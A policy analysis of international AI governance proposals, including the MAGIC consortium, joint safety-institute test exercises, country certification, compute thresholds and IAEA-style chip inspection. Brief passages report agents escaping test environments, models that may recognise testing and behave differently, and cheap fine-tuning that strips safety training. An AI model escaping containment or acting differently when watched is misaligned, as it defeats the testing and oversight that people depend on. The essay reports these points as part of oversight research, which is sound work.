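*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes a much more ambitious proposal, in which one international facility would have the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that outperform people at most valuable work. Member states would ban any training run outside the facility above a compute threshold, for which the paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). Cloud companies would have to block larger runs, and members would later restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries that did not join. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue as before.

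MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and look for designs that people could understand and keep within limits. It would make a model more capable only after showing that the existing version was safe. Its first products, shared among all members, would be specialised scientific tools, perhaps for finding new medicines. General-purpose systems would come later, along with a scheme for dividing the proceeds. States have jointly owned commercial communications satellites through Intelsat, but MAGIC's members would also have to shut down existing competitors.

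MAGIC is almost the opposite of CERN in its secrecy. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks, and have their private lives monitored. They could go to prison for revealing classified work, and could not join a similar project after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

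The monopoly would also have to grow. As developers find more efficient methods, training runs below the threshold can produce more dangerous models, so members would need to keep lowering it. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A ban that at first affected a few large companies could eventually reach small firms and universities.

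Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But the chemical industry had safer substitutes to sell. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the safer AI designs under discussion could not compete with conventional models given more computing power. Their proposal therefore needs a ban, and for the same reason a country could gain a lot by breaking it.

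The proposal deliberately leaves political feasibility aside. Under it, the United States and a few other countries would first stop advanced development at home, then build a treaty on those national bans. *Taking control* (2023), which presents the same plan, argues that a worldwide limit on computation would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race. But the leading states would have to accept that limit before MAGIC had shown it could build anything to replace what they gave up.

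### What happened when institutes tested models together

Members of the network of institutes keep their own staff, computers and laws, and combine their work for particular tests. The published exercises show that a lot can go wrong even with this limited cooperation.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension and ability in 14 languages |
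| Multilingual exercise, 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agent exercise, 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Two unnamed models in each part | Behaviour of AI agents in nine languages; hacking ability |

In the pilot, three teams gave the same model the same school mathematics test. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 96.4% when the American team ran the test, 94.8% for the British team and 89.9% for Singapore's. The teams exchanged code and transcripts, and traced the gap to their limits on answer length and how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

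The gap was wider on a reading test, though no one had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 when the Americans tested it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 73.3 when the British did. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions. Differences like these would matter if a treaty relied on test scores, for example by restricting any model that scored above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge. One country's testers might flag a model that another's would clear, and both could say they had followed the rules.

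For the multilingual exercise, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English.

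Another AI model also graded the answers, which would make large tests much cheaper if it were reliable. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Often in these cases, the model being tested had given a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when a user asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named man's hair, the AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it for encouraging the user.

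Local knowledge mattered too. Canada's graders assessed the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. They found that one prompt depended on whether T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was still in copyright, and in Canada the copyright had expired in 2016. A laboratory with one set of graders could easily have missed that.

The agent exercise was harder for both the models and the graders. In the tests on fraud and leaks, agents received 156 tasks in each language and used simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool badly, so these rates don't measure safety alone. AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases,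 depending on the judge and the language. In one task, an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classed the request as harmless.

For the cybersecurity tests, the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks, usually with ten attempts at each. On the easier of the two task sets, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other model for 57%. Seah and colleagues ran their fraud and leak tests only once for each model and language, so small differences between languages may mean little.

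A few members continued to lead the exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every institute's role and found that the leaders also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise and graded the agents' work in Kiswahili, but Singapore's institute ran the tests and designed the scoring system. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so low national income can't be the whole explanation, and either country may have preferred a smaller role. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

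The members have since agreed on their first joint guidance on common methods, which they completed around a meeting in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and find out how well a model can perform when testers work hard to get the best from it. Better guidance should prevent accidents like the one in the pilot.

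### What partners can share

Sharing test methods carries the least risk. Institutes can exchange software, instructions and scoring rules without revealing anything about a company. Publishing the test questions is riskier, because they may end up in developers' training data, and later models may then score well from having seen the answers. Some questions also contain dangerous information. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute favours openness about the purpose and method of a test, but would withhold material on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats and details of how testers got past a model's safeguards. A joint project would need a confidential channel for that material, and its members would have to trust everyone who could see it.

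Test scores are easy to share but of limited use on their own. The teams in the pilot found their error only because they shared code and transcripts too. Publishing results can also do harm. If institutes announced that a freely available model gave good advice on making a toxin, criminals would learn which model to download. Telling the developer and partner governments first would at least give them time to prepare.

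Incident reports let others prepare for a failure before it happens to them. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July 2026, other developers could check whether their own agents could do the same. The World Internet Conference found particularly clear gaps in cross-border exchange of risk information and in joint exercises. But a detailed report may also expose a weakness the company has not fixed, or give a rival government information about important networks. Partners could share a short warning immediately and the technical details after the company has fixed the problem, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

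Giving outsiders access to a private model is riskier for its owner. Usually the company keeps the weights on its own computers and lets outsiders send prompts and receive answers through an online interface. Ho and colleagues think this is enough for researchers to develop tests and try to make the model misbehave. The company still takes a risk, since someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate it.

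Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its owner's help, so a single theft could give a rival the product of years of work. A joint laboratory could keep the weights on guarded computers and let each researcher see only what a project required. These precautions would make the laboratory slower and less open than CERN, and some members would probably have less access than others.

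### Objections to joint research

Some critics worry that safety research will make AI more powerful as well as safer. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own plan. MAGIC might learn to get the same performance from smaller, more controllable models, and a company could then use the technique to make the largest models much more capable. Testing can also show people how to get more out of a model. In the pilot, the American team's careful instructions raised the model's reading score more than nine points above the British result. That was harmless in a reading test, but the same skill could help someone get better answers about weapons.

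MAGIC would review every result before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. This would catch some dangerous findings but delay useful ones, and reviewers might not recognise a risky technique until someone had combined it with another. A laboratory that worked mainly on tests and on detecting deception would produce dangerous findings less often than one that designed new models. This is a reason to keep safety research separate from frontier development, although the separation makes it harder for researchers to get access to models.

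The second difficulty is access to companies' models, though partial solutions have worked so far. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported in November 2024 that the American and British institutes had jointly tested a model from Anthropic. One of the models in the agent exercise also had private weights. Ho and colleagues add that researchers studying a model's internal workings may not need the newest one, which would let companies keep their most valuable secrets.

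However, researchers can learn little from older models about abilities that appear only in newer ones. Adan and colleagues found that none of the twelve African evaluation projects they examined had documented access to a model before its release, so the projects' evidence came too late to affect the release decision. Voluntary access can support good research, but a joint laboratory that had to warn governments about a new model would need a right to see it in time.

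A central project might also take researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Safety staff inside a company can see how engineers build a system and object before it is finished. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that companies might do less safety research if an international project did it for them. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, so that researchers could work for the project without leaving their companies. However, these researchers might hesitate to publish results that embarrassed the companies paying them.

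Concentration of power is harder to remedy. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single centre could slow research by limiting the variety of approaches, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A looser structure does not guarantee equal control, as Kenya's experience in the joint tests shows. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in such tests have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The network could adopt that rule without a treaty, but MAGIC could not adopt it because its security depends on keeping most people out. Hausenloy and colleagues would invite all countries to join the ban but admit only a few to the most advanced research. Most members would give up the right to build frontier systems and receive a share of the benefits, but they would have little say over what the facility built.

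## How could safety rules bind developers in every country?

Joint research may produce a reliable safety test, but companies can still choose not to use it. To make the test compulsory everywhere, an international body would have to write it into a standard. Countries would then turn the standard into law, appoint someone to test developers, and penalise those that fail or refuse. Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, existing international agreements on AI let each government choose whether to take these later steps.

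### From a standard to a legal duty

In 2023 the two main international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how a company should manage its AI work, for example by adopting an AI policy. India's standards bureau has adopted it as a national standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In the European Union, regulators presume that a system complies with the AI Act if it meets "harmonised" standards listed in the EU's official journal, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. A certificate that reassures buyers in India may therefore give a company no special legal protection in Europe.

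Countries also differ in whether the body that tests a model can act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead in frontier AI. Eleven of the twenty have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The other ten bodies can report that a model is dangerous but can't order the developer to fix it.

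Penalties matter too. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) note that some financial firms kept breaking the rules until regulators imposed significant penalties.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would cover every step from setting standards to imposing penalties. Its central body, an International AI Organization, would certify countries rather than companies.

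A group of states would found the organisation and agree on minimum safety standards, which each would write into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest that national regulators issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or release a model above a compute threshold, for example 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and another to operate as a company that trains such models. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could lose it if they rented computing power to unlicensed developers.

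The organisation would then examine each country and certify those that had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse AI products from any country that failed, and could also refuse to sell it advanced chips. The import ban would cover components too, so a certified country would turn away a car if its driving software came from an uncertified country, even if the car was built in a certified one.

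*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong form of enforcement. In the basic form, each certified country decides for itself whether to restrict trade. In the strong form, a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the burden of punishing a rule-breaker, but under the strong form punishment would be the default, and they would have to change the law to avoid it. However, Trager and colleagues warn that if one of a few key markets left, other countries might drop their restrictions too.

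Certifying countries would also protect commercial secrets. American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, while the international staff would mainly check how well those officials did their job. Small countries that could not afford a specialised regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

Some secrets would still be hard to protect. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the organisation might need to lower its threshold, but explaining why could reveal the discovery to Chinese competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without giving its reasons, though this might not persuade other members.

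The trade restrictions would need to survive a legal challenge. World Trade Organization rules allow countries to restrict trade to protect life or national security, but a country may have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably be allowed if they followed international standards and did reduce the risks. Software would also be difficult to stop at a border, because a customer can use a foreign model over the internet without importing anything physical.

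Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the plan could begin with a few major countries, whose trade policies would push others to join. This would work best against countries that depend on those first members. The members could exclude a small country with little harm to themselves, but excluding the United States, which has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, might hurt them more than it hurt the Americans. Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would already be regulating their own companies, so the plan offers little help if one of them refuses.

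### How aviation and financial rules changed states' behaviour

Trager and colleagues modelled their plan on three organisations that already check countries' rules: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization in shipping and the Financial Action Task Force in finance. ICAO audits how well governments apply its standards. It can't ground a country's airlines, but its members can penalise countries that fall short. The US Federal Aviation Administration does its own checks on whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it doesn't meet them. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

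Countries that fail an audit can also get help. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. ICAO later reported that the country had resolved a significant safety concern. A government that lacks trained inspectors may need this kind of help more than it needs threats.

Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to found ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying clearly became much safer, but aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also improved over those 75 years, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to ICAO.

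Finance offers more direct evidence. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries put its 40 recommendations into their own laws, and FATF assesses how well they do so. It also publishes lists of countries with weak controls and can call on its members to scrutinise business with them more closely. A listed country's banks may then find it slower and more expensive to deal with foreign banks. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to Trager and colleagues.

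That is good evidence that outside pressure can change laws, but Trager and colleagues caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. A government can pass every recommended law and still rarely prosecute anyone, so FATF also assesses results against 11 outcomes that a working system should achieve. An AI organisation would need a similar check, because a country could set up a licensing office that approved every application.

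ICAO and FATF both had powerful supporters. The United States wanted safe international air travel, and the G7 countries controlled much of the financial system that FATF set out to protect. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. The precedents show that strong states can change how weaker states behave, but they are not evidence that anyone could make the strong states comply.

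### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty with stricter controls on the most powerful models. Developers could train a model above a compute threshold only if government safety institutes found the risks acceptable. The institutes would set and revise the threshold.

The institutes or other public bodies would test each model during and after training. They would have some access to its internal workings, because testers who can only send it questions may miss a hidden danger. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the company pause. Accredited private firms could check how well the company protected its models from theft and managed risk, since that work usually exposes fewer secrets. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers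 used.

The treaty would ideally cover military models, which Trager and colleagues leave out of their proposal. It would also apply to any joint international laboratory, so a project such as MAGIC could not exempt itself from the rules it supported. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

Safety institutes would need far more power than today's voluntary network has. They would also have to trust one another, because each might get deep access only to models from its own country. If a Chinese institute approved a Chinese model, American officials would have to decide whether to trust that approval without being able to repeat the most revealing tests.

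The treaty's penalties for governments are less developed than its controls on companies. Each state would be responsible for pausing its own developers, but a state that wanted to win a race might not pause them. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives for joining. Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions could therefore provide a penalty that the treaty lacks, though they would have the same weakness against the largest AI powers.

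### How compute thresholds work

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Regulators can measure this computation fairly easily because training needs large numbers of chips from a small group of suppliers. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, when it is still possible to prevent a dangerous model from being built.

In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered American developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a rule his successor revoked. The calculation below assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Newer chips would take less time.

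| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one chip, in seconds | 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) | 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds |
| Work for one chip, in days | 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 86,400 | About 2.9 million chip-days |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 2.9 million ÷ 100,000 | About 29 days |

Only an organisation with a very large data centre could cross that threshold in a reasonable time. With 1,000 chips, the same training run would take nearly eight years. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set much lower thresholds.

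| Threshold (FLOP) | Law or proposal | Time on the same 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 25 seconds |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a proposal by Tolga Bilge | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Trager and colleagues' licensing plan | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act; proposal by the campaign group PauseAI | 2.9 days |
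| 10<sup>26</sup> | Biden's 2023 order | 29 days |

The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. Under the EU's law, a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. Bilge's proposal would allow only an international laboratory to train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP altogether.

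### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

As with MAGIC's ban, regulators would have to keep lowering any compute threshold as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold every two years, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026 would need only 10<sup>25</sup> in 2028. A company could then train it in about three days on the same 100,000 chips, and a threshold still set at 10<sup>26</sup> would not cover it.

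Recent data suggest that progress has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen, which in this case was OpenAI's own computer code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

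Regulators can't tell from these figures how far to lower a compute threshold, because loss falls both when a company uses more computation and when it finds better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI systems that help design new models. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that two years of research may have produced results just as OpenAI resumed training larger models. If so, progress could slow again once the company has caught up.

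Even a temporary jump could leave a threshold out of date. If the computation needed fell tenfold in six months instead of two years, regulators would have to cut the threshold tenfold twice a year. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, which might be too slow. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. Safety institutes could probably manage that more easily than diplomats, which is a reason to give the institutes the job, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes.

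OpenAI proposed limits on measures including loss. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A limit on loss would account for better training methods as well as larger computers. OpenAI expects further major capabilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on its own test, but does not know what they will be.

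A limit on loss would miss progress made after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on this later stage. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, and he published the company's loss curve in that article in response to OpenAI's. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a loss close to GPT-4's, although it came out almost three years later and could do much more. Companies also measure loss on different text, so their results are not directly comparable.

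### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Regulators could instead apply a rule when a model reaches a dangerous capability, such as being able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Because a capability threshold depends on what a model can do, it would cover a small, efficient model that a compute threshold missed and exempt a large model that could only predict the weather.

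Capabilities are hard to measure reliably. The safety institutes' pilot showed that a model's score depends partly on how carefully testers write their instructions, so a developer could try to stay below a capability threshold by testing its model less carefully. Testers also can't think of every dangerous ability in advance, and OpenAI expects future models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. A model that behaves differently during a test could pass and still be dangerous.

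Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about what tests can prove. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that if a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge, it is probably safe in that respect, but that a high score doesn't prove it is dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be little help in a laboratory. He suggests more convincing experiments, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to prove that the model is safe.

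The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is that a reactor's chance of core damage should be less than 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. AI testers have no equivalent method for a model that might deceive its users, and Britain's AI testing institute has said that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

Capability tests also come late. Developers can test a partly trained model, but by the time it shows a dangerous ability, someone could already steal it. Using both computation and capability thresholds would reduce these problems. Before training, the computation threshold would identify which models needed attention, and capability tests would then determine what the developer could do next. The computation threshold would still miss small models that turned out to be dangerous.

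### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The EU already applies its AI rules to foreign companies without an international certification system. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) explains that the draft AI Act covered providers in other countries if people used their systems' output in the EU. The final law kept this rule. An American or Chinese company that wants European customers must therefore comply, even if all its staff and computers are elsewhere.

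European regulators have leverage over companies that want to sell in the EU, even if those companies' home governments never sign a treaty. Foreign governments also pay nothing to set this up. Because a company may find it cheaper to build one version of a model than two, the EU's rules can affect customers elsewhere.

Companies can avoid the EU's rules by staying out of Europe, or by releasing their best models there later. The rules would also do little about a model that a company used only inside its laboratory in another country. Trager and colleagues' plan would regulate that company through its own government, which would need to license the training run to keep the country's certification. The EU could enforce its rules alone, but regulating work inside foreign laboratories would require other governments' cooperation.

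### Licensed independent verifiers

Governments may not have enough skilled staff to test every frontier model, but they could license independent verification organisations, which are private expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes several American laws that use or explore the idea.

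California passed a law in September 2026 that lets verifiers earn official recognition by showing expertise and independence, but it doesn't require developers to hire them. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Virginia is studying the idea. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have independent auditors examine their assessments of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require checks every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce.

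Verifiers may struggle to stay independent of the companies they check. Frontier companies usually decide who tests their models, what the testers can see and how long they have. Sometimes they also pay the testers. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators in their laboratories, with access similar to an employee's. This could let evaluators find problems before release, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there have already been disputes over publishing results. Lawmakers could require companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the verifier.

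Kalkar and colleagues argue that a positive finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined. If a company updates its model every few weeks, the version examined in an annual audit will soon be out of date.

For verification to work internationally, countries would have to accept each other's verifiers. Otherwise a developer might need a separate test for every market. In other industries, international accreditation networks check the bodies that issue certificates, so a certificate from one country is valid in another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends extending these networks to AI. A Chinese developer could then hire a verifier in China to meet European rules, if the EU trusted China's licensing of verifiers. Trager and colleagues' organisation could help by judging whether a country's licensing was good enough.

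### The appeal for red lines by the end of 2026

Some uses of AI may be dangerous enough to ban outright. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The organisers' examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but they left the choice of red lines to governments and scientists.

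Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026. The September 2026 Call and Guterres's request for a framework are only early steps toward one, and the General Assembly's December meeting can't adopt a resolution, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on loss, signed the appeal as an individual, as did Anthropic's head of information security. The supporting organisations include the Chinese developer Z.ai but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

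Parts of the agreement already exist. The organisers note that the United States and China have agreed not to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and that UNESCO's members have adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But the recommendation is not binding, and a government can easily support a ban on something it has no plans to do. A ban on training certain models would be harder to agree on because it would affect what leading companies are building now.

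National laws offer negotiators little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that the twenty middle powers it studied had mostly banned things they could already control under existing laws. Fewer bans covered the most severe risks. Of the 39 absolute bans it identified, 27 specified no way to detect a breach.

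## How would an institution detect violations and respond to them?

Without a way to detect breaches, each party to an agreement has to trust the others to report honestly on their own laboratories. Verification, which means checking that the other parties keep the agreement, reduces the need for that trust. The usual model is the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, which combine accounting, monitoring and inspections. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at over 1,400 facilities. That is roughly ten days per facility. Inspectors can find that a state has broken the rules, but governments then have to decide how to respond.

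### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

A state with a full safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and describes the facilities that hold it. Inspectors compare the facilities' records with the state's reports and measure the material themselves. They leave cameras in storage areas and seals on containers to monitor the material between visits. The seals let inspectors detect whether someone has opened a container, but don't prevent it.

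The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might cheat, such as falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors have left. The state could also take a large amount of material at once or a little at a time over many months. Inspectors look for gradual removal by checking whether the material that entered a facility matches what left and what remains. They have to visit often enough to catch a sudden removal.

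How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how much of it a bomb needs and how fast a state could convert it. The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so a finished bomb could contain less. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made the other parts.

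The table gives the official values. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched when that share reaches 20%.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
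| Either one in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should detect a theft within roughly the time it takes to convert the stolen material for use in a weapon. Low-enriched reactor fuel takes longer to convert than highly enriched uranium, so it needs far fewer visits. *IAEA Chief Warns Iran Over Blocked Inspections*, from the news aggregator Particle News, gives the guideline for highly enriched uranium as one check a month.

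Inspectors who only counted declared material would never find a secret plant. To address this, the IAEA adopted a model for an additional protocol in 1997, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states with full safeguards agreements had such a protocol in force in 2024. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. This shows how much harder it is to rule out secret work than to check an inventory, but it doesn't imply that the 61 states were hiding anything.

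### What inspectors would count in AI

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material, because they are scarce physical objects that a developer needs in large numbers. In this analogy, a data centre would correspond to an enrichment plant, and a training run to enrichment.

Model weights fit the comparison with nuclear material badly. An inspector can find a shortage if someone takes 25 kg of uranium from a store, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. The copy is also as good as the original and can be copied again.

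An AI institution could still borrow the IAEA's rule for timing inspections. It would estimate how quickly a developer with a given number of hidden chips could complete a forbidden training run. The times below are for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Hidden chips | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
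| 5,000 | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

Monthly visits might be enough to interrupt a developer with 1,000 chips, but a site with 100,000 would need constant monitoring. The figures used in nuclear inspections rest on physics, so 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. But the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so the institution would have to keep updating its inspection schedule.

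*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas people use AI throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the danger. Each of these differences makes inspection harder. For example, an inspector who finds a warehouse full of AI chips has less reason for alarm than one who finds bomb-grade uranium metal, because the chips might be doing ordinary work for a business such as a bank.

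Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the comparison fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy won't work for AI. In one of the reviewed studies, Jeffrey Ding looked at American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies took a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI inspectors would have the same problem in data centres, which contain many trade secrets.

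Counting chips would also do little about models that already exist. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, which no data-centre inspector would notice. Chip checks can help stop someone from building a new frontier model, but misuse of existing models needs other remedies.

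### Ways to monitor chips and data centres

With a chip register, an institution would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard, recording its owner and location. New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few factories make them. Chips already sold would be harder to register, and some have been smuggled. Gomes reports that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough to finish a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in under a week if someone put them in one place.

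Data-centre owners could also declare where their sites are, how many chips they hold and how much electricity they use. Inspectors could compare the declarations with power bills, satellite images and the chip register. The list of public cloud sites would be manageable. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found 101 cloud regions offering AI chips in 30 countries, 49 of them in the United States and China. Private and military data centres would be harder to list, because their owners don't advertise them.

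The IAEA once let states wait to describe a new facility until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. It now requires a description as soon as a state decides to build. A similar rule for data centres would give inspectors time to plan their equipment before any chips were installed.

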